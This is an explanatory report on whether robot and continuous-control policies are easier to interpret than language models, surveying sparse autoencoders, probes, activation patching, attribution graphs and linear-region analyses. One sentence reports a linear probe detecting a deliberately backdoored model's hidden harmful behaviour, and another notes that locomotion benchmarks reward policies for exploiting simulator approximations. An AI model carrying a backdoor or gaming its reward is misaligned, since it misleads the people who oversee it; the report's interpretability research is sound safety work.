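# Are robot and continuous-control networks easier to interpret than language models?

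## What are these models, and what would count as easier to interpret?

A policy is the network that turns what an agent observes into its next action. In a robot arm or a simulated animal, it takes in sensor readings and puts out motor commands many times a second. Engineers choose the architecture and training procedure, but training sets the weights, so a policy can make a robot or simulated animal walk or grasp well while nobody knows how it does so. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it. Researchers usually reverse engineer the network by breaking it into parts, guessing what each part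 does, and testing the guesses.

Most interpretability research has focused on language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, notes that researchers developed its methods mainly on transformers that generate text. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (Häon et al., 2025) found relatively little comparable work on robots. Claims about whether control networks are easier or harder to interpret therefore still rest partly on expectation. Two loose terms also confuse the argument. "Control network" covers models that differ in size by a factor of tens of thousands, and "easier" has several meanings, so a network may be easier to interpret in one sense but not in another.

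### Three kinds of control network

A state-based policy receives the physical state as a short list of numbers. A typical task for such a policy is HalfCheetah-v5, a standard test in the MuJoCo physics simulator in which a flat, two-legged figure has to run forward. Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, trained a policy for it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. Their network takes in 17 numbers for posture, joint angles and velocities, and puts out 6 torques, one for each joint. It has two hidden layers of 256 units and about 72,000 adjustable parameters. The inputs are all proprioception, an agent's readings of its own body, so the network doesn't have to recognise anything before it acts.

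A pixel-based policy receives images and must infer the state from them. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that steers an agent through randomly generated mazes toward a piece of cheese. The input images don't label any pixel as wall, agent or cheese. The network has 3.5 million parameters, about fifty times as many as the running policy, and 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image and produces a stack of grids, called channels, each marking where some pattern occurs. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When it was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

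A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts from a vision-language model already trained on images and text, and adds motor actions to its outputs. Given a camera view of a table and a typed instruction such as "put the cup on the plate", the model moves a robot arm. *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (2025) used a single Franka Emika Panda arm. VLAs generally work on tokens, the units of a transformer's input and output, which here can be pieces of text, patches of an image or parts of an action. Many VLAs have billions of parameters. A VLA is closer in size and architecture to a language model than to the running policy, so a finding about VLAs may not hold for the running policy, or vice versa.

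Besides these three, there are world models. A world model predicts how the environment will change, often given the agent's actions, and doesn't have to choose actions itself. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) traces the idea to a 2018 design by Ha and Schmidhuber in which one network compresses each image into a short code, a recurrent network (one that carries a memory from step to step) predicts the next code, and a linear controller picks the actions. The later Dreamer systems train policies on a world model's predictions, and researchers have run one version, DayDreamer, on a real robot. The distinction between world models and policies is no longer sharp. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) describes recent "world action models", which start from pretrained video generators and predict future observations together with actions.

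### The basic tools

Each unit in a layer takes a numerical value, its activation, on any input. Researchers treat the activations of a 256-unit layer as a point in a space of 256 dimensions. A feature is a property that the network represents in that space. Barez and colleagues define it as a geometric structure whose activation both predicts the presence of a concept and affects how the model responds to it. In practice, researchers mostly look for a direction and measure how far the activations extend along it. A circuit is a small set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. In the maze network, a circuit might run from filters that respond to the cheese, through channels that mark its position, to the output for moving left.

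Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties, which makes a network harder to interpret than if each neuron stood for one feature. One proposed cause is superposition, in which the network stores more features than the layer has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A 256-dimensional space can hold only 256 mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, when there are no more features than neurons.

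The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the best-known tool for pulling overlapping features apart. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder multiplies an activation vector h by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a nonlinear function, and the result is a list of numbers z, usually several times longer than h. Its decoder multiplies z by another matrix to rebuild an approximation ĥ. Each column of the decoder's matrix is a direction in the original space, and the matching entry of z gives the amount of that direction to add. Training minimises the average, over many activations, of

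‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term sums the absolute values of the entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero, and the constant λ sets how strong that push is. Penalizing the number of nonzero entries would be more direct, but that number has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't use it. Designers typically also fix each decoder column at length one. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the entries of z and lengthening the columns to compensate, while just as many entries stayed active.

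With an eightfold expansion, an SAE on one hidden layer of the running policy would yield 2,048 candidate features. The SAE is trained only for sparsity and accurate reconstruction, so somebody still has to check whether each candidate corresponds to anything. Sharkey and colleagues add that an SAE decomposes the activations but doesn't explain how the weights compute them.

To probe a network, a researcher chooses a quantity in advance, such as the position of a ball, and trains a simple model, usually linear, to predict it from the network's activations. Accurate predictions show that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. A flexible enough probe can also find patterns in noise, so careful studies train a second probe on random labels for comparison. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed two world models of the Atari games Breakout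 and Pong. Linear probes recovered object positions and scores, and nonlinear ones did only marginally better. When Zhang shifted the hidden states along the directions the probes had found, the models' predictions changed with them, which is evidence that the models use this information.

Activation patching tests for use directly. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces the activations of some part with those from another input, lets the rest of the computation proceed, and measures how much the output changes. The measure can be any single number, such as the probability of turning left. Steering adds a direction to the activations, or fixes a feature at a chosen value, while the model runs:

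h′ = h + αv

Here v is the direction and α the strength. Often, v is the average activation on examples of one behaviour minus the average on examples of its opposite. If behaviour changes as expected, the direction influences it causally, though the edit may also have disturbed other features.

Control complicates both methods because a changed action changes what the agent sees next, and the effects accumulate over time. A test at a single moment can therefore miss effects that would appear in a full episode, called a closed-loop rollout.

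### Five yardsticks for "easier"

Work on explainable reinforcement learning often measures interpretability with a single number. *ORCAID* (2026), which turns continuous-control policies into rules, follows common practice in using the parameter count. By that measure, the running policy is more interpretable than every language model, even if nobody has examined either network. The parameter count does affect how much there is to explain, but a small network can still be hard to explain. Barez and colleagues propose judging interpretability claims on several dimensions at once, including completeness, stability, causal validity and usefulness to people. These four, together with the effort required, make five criteria suited to comparing kinds of network.

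Coverage is the share of the behaviour that an explanation accounts for. Researchers can measure it by replacing part of the network with their reconstruction and checking how much of the original performance remains, relative to a baseline with that part disabled. For a walking policy, performance would be the reward over whole episodes.

Effort includes researchers' time, computation and labelled data, and the amount needed varies enormously. A person can inspect a few channels by eye, whereas training one kind of sparse replacement for the layers of a 9-billion-parameter language model can take thousands of hours on graphics processors.

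A good explanation lets a researcher predict what will happen when they remove a part of the network, keep only that part, or set it to a new value. Predicting the results of these interventions is a stricter test than fitting past behaviour, because many wrong accounts of a mechanism fit the same behaviour.

Naming is whether a person can describe the model's parts in words. Researchers also need to check those descriptions, for example by measuring whether people given an explanation predict the model's behaviour on new inputs better than people without one, or whether two people describe the same part similarly.

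Transfer is whether the explanation holds for other networks, including copies retrained from another seed (the random number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data), networks that control different bodies, and larger models. Yasui and colleagues recorded 5,000 steps of a running policy for HalfCheetah, a simulated body, grouped similar body states together, and found ten phases that followed one another in a nearly periodic order. In *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies* (Yasui, Matuki and Sato, 2026), they report that the method gave no consistent phases for two other simulated bodies, Ant and Walker2D. They scored how reliably each phase gives way to one particular successor, on a scale where values near 1 mean a regular cycle. HalfCheetah reached 0.78, Ant 0.17 and Walker2D 0.01. A revised method, which also uses the policy's actions and the next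 states, raised Ant to 0.46 but Walker2D only to 0.02. Neither method uses the activations of the hidden layers, so the phases describe the gait and only indirectly the network that produces it.

The maze network shows that the yardsticks can give very different results. By looking at the activations, Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network track the position of the cheese. That is a good result for naming, and it took little work. Prediction went fairly well. When they patched those channels with activations from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the most likely move at a key junction changed in 40% of 200 mazes. With activations from a maze where the cheese was in the same place, it changed in 11%. If the channels carried only the cheese's position, that second figure would have been zero. Setting a single activation out of 32,768 to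 a high value often sent the agent toward the matching part of the maze, though this did not work for every part.

Coverage was worse. Each square's score was the average probability, along the direct path to it, that the agent would make the right move. Editing one channel gave a score of 0.647 on small mazes and editing all eleven gave 0.695, but moving the real cheese redirected the agent more strongly than either edit. The agent must therefore have other mechanisms for seeking cheese that the paper did not identify.

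### Who expects what

Those who expect control and game-playing networks to be tractable point to small models with visible goals. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a network that solves box-pushing puzzles and found an internal plan that predicts its moves about 50 steps ahead. They call it an "excellent model organism" for learned planning, as fruit flies and mice are in biology. *Decision Transformer Interpretability* studies a small transformer trained on a grid world and presents its results as evidence that circuit analysis can work on small models that simulate goal-directed behaviour. These examples support the view that small agents can be readable, but both use discrete moves on a grid, so they provide little evidence about networks that control continuous quantities such as joint angles.

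Neel Nanda, a language-model interpretability researcher, gave reasons on both sides in a post on open problems in reinforcement learning. He advised starting with discrete states and actions, partly because they make it easier to construct counterfactual inputs, meaning pairs of nearly identical situations that lead to importantly different actions. Activation patching uses such pairs. Moving one wall in a maze produces a clean pair, while slightly changing a joint angle may shift every activation a little and barely affect the action. Nanda also guessed that small transformers might be easiest to start with, because token sequences seem to suit discrete logical structure and attention makes the flow of information easier to follow than in a convolutional network.

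In the same post, Nanda warned against assuming that smaller networks are simpler. A smaller network may have more superposition, because it has fewer dimensions, and may form more confusing abstractions. In Nanda's experience, small language models had generally been easier to interpret than large ones, but small image models had been harder. Nanda expected agents trained by reinforcement learning to be harder to interpret than ordinary networks overall, because their training data shift as their actions change and because training may leave behind "vestigial organs", circuits that helped early on but no longer serve any purpose. Nanda described these as tentative guesses, having seen only two main attempts to reverse-engineer such systems.

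Continuous inputs raise a different kind of objection. Arvind Ramesh's *Mechanistic interpretability for non-NLP people, a primer*, written for control and robotics engineers, calls features the alphabet of a network's internal language. Text comes in discrete tokens that people already know how to read and recombine, so it is natural to look for features such as "this input mentions the Eiffel Tower". A controller that reads continuous sensors has no tokens and therefore no obvious alphabet. Ramesh concludes that finding its features takes more work, not that they are missing, and holds that almost every technique carries over to any transformer, including one that controls a machine. That claim does not cover the running policy, which is not a transformer.

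Sharkey and colleagues warn that SAEs and related methods do not apply straightforwardly to every architecture. For recurrent models, Barez and colleagues list as open questions how the models store and update information and how to trace causes from one memory state to the next. The survey suggests that convolutional networks may have circuits that separate more cleanly than those of transformers, because each filter processes only a small patch of the image at a time. However, there are few large-scale studies of modern convolutional networks.

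## How well are language models understood?

Language models are the most studied networks, so they are the standard against which this report compares control networks. Researchers can now trace how a large language model reaches some short answers, and can change an answer by editing an intermediate step, but they cannot explain most of what such a model computes. Much of this progress depends on text, which helps researchers interpret a model in several ways that joint angles and torques do not.

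### What text gives an interpreter

A language model's tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, which makes it easy to write the counterfactual inputs that activation patching needs. In text these are called minimal pairs, meaning two prompts that differ in one word but call for different answers. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The keys to the cabinet", which needs "are", and "The key to the cabinet", which needs "is". The researcher knows in advance which token matters, and can patch activations from one sentence into the other to find the parts of the model that carry the noun's number. The same method works for facts, since replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" changes the answer from Paris to Rome.

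The vocabulary also offers a way to read the middle of the network. At each token position, a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Attention layers add information from earlier positions to it, and feed-forward layers add the results of computation at that position. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies that final step early. The researcher takes the vector h_ℓ after layer ℓ, skips all the remaining layers and computes

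softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

The top-ranked tokens at a given layer show what the model would predict if it stopped there, and repeating the calculation at every layer shows when an answer emerges. Barez and colleagues describe a twelve-layer model reading the sequence A B C A B. The token that continues the pattern, C, may enter the top 20 at layer 6 but not rank first until the final layer.

The logit lens assumes that a middle layer stores a concept along the same direction as the last layer. This assumption is often wrong in early layers, and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites evidence that the method fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT. A variant, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer that makes the readout match the model's final prediction. Because of this training, it tends to skip the intermediate steps and show the final answer too soon.

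*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes the Jacobian lens, a newer method from the AI company Anthropic that instead measures how h_ℓ influences the final vectors. A small change to h_ℓ shifts the final vectors at that position and all later ones, and the Jacobian is the matrix that describes this shift to first order. Averaging the Jacobian over positions and a thousand prompts gives one matrix J_ℓ per layer, and the readout becomes softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)). Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

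The Jacobian lens shows "spider" in the model's middle layers when the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, swaps made the expected new answer the model's top prediction in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned and made public, accepts the main claims and calls the lens useful but limited.

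The lens finds only concepts that a single token can name, its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and it never captures more than 10% of the variance in the activations. It also misses much routine processing. The researchers gave a model a Spanish passage and swapped the Spanish direction for the French one. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for an author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. This sort of routine processing, where the lens's vocabulary helps least, is perhaps the closest thing in a language model to what a walking policy does.

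Text makes features easier to label, too. A researcher collects the passages that activate a feature most strongly and has another language model describe what they share. A model then uses the description to predict whether the feature will activate on new passages. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) used this method to score a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features on Gemma-2-2B. The average score was 0.78, where 1 means that the descriptions predict activations perfectly. This score doesn't measure what share of the features a person would find meaningful.

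Finally, researchers can have a model describe activations in words. In one of the Jacobian-lens experiments, they told a model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and added the direction for a concept such as lightning. The model named the concept in most trials. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together, one to turn an activation into a paragraph of text and the other to turn the paragraph back into an activation. The reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variance, but the paragraphs sometimes contain false details, such as a particular king when the passage mentions only the dynasty. Barez and colleagues warn that similar tools may reconstruct the original prompt and guess an explanation from it. Such descriptions are a good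 source of hypotheses, but each hypothesis needs a separate test.

### What researchers have traced

The most complete explanations are for small tasks. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, using Fourier transforms. Researchers understood this strategy only afterwards. Aghzal and colleagues note that most successful explanations still come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs.

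Attribution graphs extend the approach to large models, one prompt at a time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, start by training a cross-layer transcoder. Like an SAE, it has many features of which few are active at once, but it learns to reproduce the outputs of the feed-forward layers from the residual stream. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, the researchers then hold the model's attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed, and add error terms so that the rewritten network gives exactly the original output. Feature-to-feature effects are now linear. The contribution of a source feature s to the input of a target feature t is

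A(s→t) = a_s w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of the source and w(s→t) sums the weights along all direct paths between the two. The researchers prune the weak nodes and connections, group similar features by hand into "supernodes", and test the resulting story by suppressing features in the original model.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in 2024, using 30 million features. The prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" produced a graph in which Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with features for capitals to favour "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features made the model name other state capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, made it answer "Sacramento". The graph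 also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

The same study found that the model plans rhymes when it writes poetry. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began, and suppressing the "rabbit" feature led the model to write a line ending in "habit". The researchers found planned-word features in about half of the poems they examined. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along separate paths, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit. Language models may also represent numbers along curves, which single directions describe poorly.

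Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that, for one model, attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even there the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, so these examples don't explain the whole network.

Analysing language models with attribution graphs is taking less manual work. Anthropic (2025) released software that builds the graphs for popular open-weight models. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model group the nodes into supernodes. It recovered a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts that required a two-step answer about capitals. This automates reading a graph but doesn't recover anything the transcoder failed to capture.

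### Where the explanations fall short

Interpretability methods still miss a good deal of what language models compute. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the feed-forward layers of an 18-layer model with a 10-million-feature transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy tokens, and including them would have raised the figure. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, even the 30-million-feature transcoder had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. The method's graphs often still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections after pruning. Because the method holds attention fixed, it shows what information moved between words but not why the model moved it. The SAEs that Ye and colleagues tested were also incomplete, explaining 70% of the variance in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and 59% in one of Llama-3.1-8B.

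Some features that SAEs find are hard to label simply. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied features that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. When the researchers removed the directions of these features from the activations and trained a new SAE, almost no such features came back, so the features reflect something in the model and not an accident of training. Some track the position in a sentence or paragraph. Others seem to stand for whatever the current text is about, so a fixed label would be wrong for them. The researchers steered the model along 11 pairs of these features and had a language model compare the output with passages on which the features had been active. The judge could not decide in 2–5% of cases when the passages came from the same text, and in 53–80% when they came from other texts.

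A good label for a feature does not show that the model learned it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson et al., 2025) compared SAEs trained on Pythia language models with SAEs trained on versions of those models with random weights. In many settings, the two groups had similar scores for both labelling and reconstruction. This is plausibly because a random network still passes on much of its input, so a feature can respond to a particular word without any learned computation.

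Ye and colleagues found a similarly small gap when they tested whether a few features could identify properties of a text, such as its sentiment. On Gemma-2-2B, SAE features scored 0.85, the model's feed-forward units 0.83, and a randomly initialised model 0.80. Studies that report readable features in a robot policy need the same comparison with a randomly initialised model.

Practical gains from SAEs have been modest. Ye and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which SAE features steered models less well than simple baselines, and sometimes did worse than linear probes on downstream tasks. In their own tests on Gemma-2-2B, edits aimed at one attribute of an entity, such as a country's capital, left its other attributes unchanged (0.985 out of 1) but almost never changed the intended one (0.002). Simpler tools can work well for detection. Barez and colleagues describe a linear probe that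 detected the hidden harmful behaviour of a deliberately backdoored model with an AUROC above 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The difficulties grow when a language model has to act. Aghzal and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as it navigated live websites, choosing each action from a list. In 32.6% of 2,071 actions, it chose something not on the list, often a search box that the page did not have. A linear probe predicted these errors before the model generated any text, with an AUROC of 0.80. Steering along the probe's direction corrected 85% of the errors and disrupted 7% of valid actions, but a small change in how the prompt listed the actions removed much of the effect. Adjusting particular attention heads and feed-forward layers corrected at most 8.9% of the errors, and off-the-shelf SAEs yielded no interpretable features that explained them.

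Minimal pairs also failed. When the researchers removed the valid action that the agent had chosen, it invented an action in only 38% of cases, and the two runs then diverged too much to compare. Control networks present the same problems, so a fair comparison would match a policy in a full episode with a language-model agent, and a policy at a single frozen moment with a language model answering one prompt.

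### Scorecard

The ratings below are rough judgements across different models and methods. Language models rate lowest on coverage, so that is where control networks have the most room to do better. Naming is the hardest area for control networks to match without a vocabulary.

| Yardstick | Language models | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Low | Attribution graphs gave insight on about a quarter of prompts, and then into only part of the mechanism. |
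| Effort | High, but falling | Large sparse replacements cost a lot to train; shared tools and automatic labels make later analyses cheaper. |
| Prediction | Good for some single steps, poor for agents | Concept swaps gave the expected answer in 54–70% of trials; edits to components corrected at most 8.9% of the web agent's errors. |
| Naming | High, but easy to overrate | Labels predict activations fairly well, but features from random networks often score about as well. |
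| Transfer | Mixed | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the rhyme planning of Claude 3.5 Haiku again in Opus 4.6, but SAEs trained from different seeds find partly different features. |

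## Does small size make a control network readable?

A policy for HalfCheetah can be very small. One with 17 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and 6 outputs has (17 × 64 + 64) + (64 × 64 + 64) + (64 × 6 + 6) = 5,702 parameters, counting weights and biases. A VLA with 7 billion parameters has about 1.2 million times as many. The whole HalfCheetah policy would fit on about a dozen printed pages. Those pages would specify exactly what the network computes, but a reader might still have no idea how it makes the body run.

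### What a researcher can check exhaustively

At this size, researchers can run some tests on every part of the network instead of a sample. They can record all 128 hidden units at every step, and disable each unit and each of the 8,128 possible pairs in turn. They can also delete each parameter in turn and run a full 1,000-step episode each time. That takes 5.7 million simulator steps, about as many as an ordinary training run. The same test on a 7-billion-parameter VLA would take 7 billion episodes.

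Testing every combination of units is still impossible, because the 128 units form about 3 × 10³⁸ subsets. This matters because the role of units that compensate for one another may be visible only when several are disabled together. Testing every state is also impossible, since even ten values for each of the 17 inputs give 10¹⁷ states.

The behavior of a control network can sometimes be proved rather than tested. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) used a solver to check whether any state within given bounds leads to an action within given bounds. This could prove, for example, that a lunar lander near the ground never thrusts toward it. However, the networks had hidden layers of at most 16 units, and verification time rose steeply with size, as theory predicts.

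### A patchwork of linear controllers

Hidden units often apply a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In any given state, each unit is therefore either on or off. As long as the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the network only multiplies and adds, so it reduces to a single linear formula. With s for the state, a for the action, and W and b for each layer's weights and biases,

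a = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁s + b₁) + b₂) + b₃ = Gs + c

D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. For HalfCheetah, G has 6 × 17 = 102 entries and c has 6. Each entry of G is a gain, such as how much the torque on the rear thigh changes for each extra radian of body pitch. Engineers design controllers of this form by hand, and in a technique called gain scheduling they switch between several as conditions change. A ReLU policy similarly switches between linear controllers, with a G and c for each region of the state space that shares an on/off pattern. Smooth hidden units, such as tanh units, have no such regions, and a linear formula only approximates them locally.

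At a typical boundary between regions, one unit switches on or off, which changes G by a rank-one matrix (a single column multiplied by a single row). Neighbouring controllers are therefore closely related. The effective rank of these changes over a gait cycle, or how many independent directions they span, has to be measured separately.

In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) counted the linear regions that policies pass through, each of which has its own linear formula. They used PPO to train 18 network shapes on HalfCheetah, Walker, Ant and Swimmer, with 32 to 192 hidden units in one to four layers and five seeds each. They then drew a straight line between each pair of successive states and computed exactly where it crossed a region boundary. On HalfCheetah, trajectories from the finished policies crossed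 tens of thousands of boundaries, and the number grew roughly in proportion to the number of units. Many of these crossings fall between steps, when the policy computes nothing, so it uses at most 1,000 linear formulas in a 1,000-step episode.

Along a fixed trajectory from the finished policy, the number of crossings rose by only about 50% during training. A larger rise might be expected, since smaller regions allow finer control where the policy spends its time. Cohan and colleagues also measured the trajectories that the policy produced at each stage of training. The number of crossings along these started near zero and climbed, but the trajectories lengthened faster, so the number of crossings per unit of distance fell, ending in the same range as along trajectories of random actions. In a flat slice through the input space of a policy with two layers of 32 units, they found 1,365 regions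 before training and 1,467 after it.

Most of the division into small regions therefore exists before training. Cohan and colleagues conclude that training mostly fine-tunes the function and makes it only slightly more intricate. This suggests that many boundaries between regions come from the random starting weights and don't mark anything important in the gait, so a list of all the regions would explain the network poorly even though it would describe it completely.

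### How little the benchmarks require

Some of these tasks need only a single linear formula rather than a patchwork. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) trained linear policies on six locomotion tasks and compared them with published results for neural networks. The linear policy scored 3,651 on Hopper against the neural network's 3,668, 5,234 against 5,594 on Walker, 6,440 against 6,482 on Humanoid, and 4,149 against 4,800 on HalfCheetah. When the researchers first passed the state through a fixed layer of random sine functions and trained only the output weights, the policy beat the neural network on five of the six tasks.

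Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, found linear policies with an even simpler method. They started with a matrix of zeros, ran episodes with small random changes added to it and subtracted from it, and moved the matrix toward the changes that got higher rewards. Their linear policies got higher rewards on Hopper and Walker2d than SAC, a leading algorithm for training neural policies, did in published results. But on HalfCheetah, their average reward was 5,024 after 10 million steps, while SAC reached about 11,500.

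These results may reflect the benchmarks more than walking itself. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) suggests that the tasks reward exploiting the simulator's approximations more than learning a reasonable way to walk. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that policies trained in the standard way fell over after small pushes and could not get up. When they trained a walker from many starting positions, including lying on the ground, the linear policy learned to get up and move forward, but its gait was less efficient than the neural network's. *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (2023) uses no feedback. Its oscillators have tens of parameters and move the joints on a preset schedule, and the resulting gait transferred from simulation to a real robot.

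So a competent policy for these tasks can be very simple, but a trained network may not have found a simple one. On HalfCheetah, SAC networks get more than twice the reward of linear policies, so they are probably doing something that one matrix can't. Kohler and colleagues trained linear maps, decision trees and very small networks to imitate SAC policies on four MuJoCo tasks, including HalfCheetah. On average, the copies performed much worse than the originals.

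Even a linear policy is harder to interpret than it looks. When Mania and colleagues repeated training from 100 seeds, some of the humanoid policies hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl. These policies all have the same form and differ only in their gains. The gait depends on both the gains and the body, so a reader has to simulate the body, or reason about its physics, to learn what gait a particular matrix produces.

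### Phases of a running gait

A gait divides naturally into phases, which are larger units than linear regions, and Yasui and colleagues used ten of them to describe their HalfCheetah policy. To find the phases, they projected the recorded states onto a plane with UMAP, which keeps similar states close together, and then clustered the points. They chose the number of clusters that made the next phase most predictable. Rendered images show the body in the air with its limbs spread in phase 0. The front leg lands in phase 1, the rear leg pulls in during phases 2 and 3, the body leans back in phase 4, and it rises again in phase 5. Of the 546 recorded states in phase 5, 276 led straight back to phase 0 and 244 led to phase 6, which begins a detour with a second landing and jump.

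For each phase, the researchers fitted an Explainable Boosting Machine, a model that predicts each torque as a sum of separate curves, one for each state variable. In the air, torso height and the thigh angles contributed most. In phase 2, just after the landing, the front foot's torque depended mainly on the body's pitching speed and the rear thigh's speed. Pitching speed also contributed much more to the torques in phase 5 when phase 6 came next. Yasui and colleagues infer that the policy selects between the two routes based on pitching speed. An analysis averaged over whole episodes would probably have missed this, because pitching speed matters only briefly.

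The fitted models explained between 61% and 90% of the variance in the actions. The lowest figure was for phase 1, when impact with the ground causes sharp changes in torque. Yasui and colleagues argue that the models only need to capture which variables matter. That may be enough to summarize the gait, but a model that misses much of what happens at landing might not keep the body running.

The method uses only recorded states and actions, so it explains the policy's behaviour, not its weights, and would work the same way on any other controller. A linear policy has no internal phases, but its gait would still have phases because the controller and the body produce the cycle together. Different variables could even appear to matter in different phases while the gains stayed the same, since a variable contributes more when it varies more. The results therefore don't support the paper's suggestion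 that the network has acquired an internal phase structure. To show such a structure, researchers would need to find units or directions that track the phase, change them, and see whether the gait changes as expected. They could test the proposed branching rule more easily by altering the pitching speed during phase 5.

### Fully visible but unexplained

A network can be written out in full as a formula with a few thousand terms and still have no description that a person could use. Such a description would have to be much shorter than the formula and still predict what the network does, and it may not exist. Nanda also warns that smaller networks may form more confusing abstractions.

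The best evidence comes from networks even smaller than the HalfCheetah policy. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has studied in most detail a family of recurrent networks that read a list of numbers and report the position of the second largest. It accepts an explanation of a network only if a researcher can use it to deduce the network's accuracy from its weights, at least as precisely as by spending the same amount of computation on random examples.

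For a 10-parameter network that reads two numbers, ARC checked each linear region and predicted an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. For a 32-parameter network that reads three numbers, approximate symmetries reduced the number of cases, and ARC considers the network more or less understood. ARC could not fully explain the next network it studied closely, which has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Five of its 16 hidden units keep track of the largest number so far, in some cases leaving out one recent number, but most of the other 11 have denser connections that are harder to untangle. Checking every region no longer works, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, and a recurrent network that reads ten numbers is in effect ten layers deep.

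Readers made further progress in a comment thread, *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)*. One commenter approximated the activity of four units from the largest and second-largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. Another found that disabling almost any unit badly reduced accuracy, and described a spiral path that the hidden state follows over time, but neither account met ARC's standard.

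The HalfCheetah policy has 13 times as many parameters as that network. It has only two hidden layers, so a single decision is easier to trace than ten recurrent steps. But predicting the policy's reward from its weights would mean following hundreds of decisions through the physics of the body. Language models don't come close to meeting this standard either. *AlgZoo* is therefore strong evidence against assuming that small networks are easy to explain completely, but it doesn't show that they are as hard to interpret as large ones.

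### Policies designed to be read

Another approach is to build the policy in a readable form from the start. Decision trees are the usual example, since each action follows from a short series of questions, such as whether the torso is above a certain height. Kohler and colleagues produced roughly 40,000 small policies by imitation and wrote them as Python programs with every operation spelled out. They used a program's running time as a stand-in for the effort of following one decision, and its file size for the effort of reading the whole policy. Trees ran faster because each decision follows only one path through the tree, but a small network could have a smaller file than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The study measured only the programs and did not test human readers.

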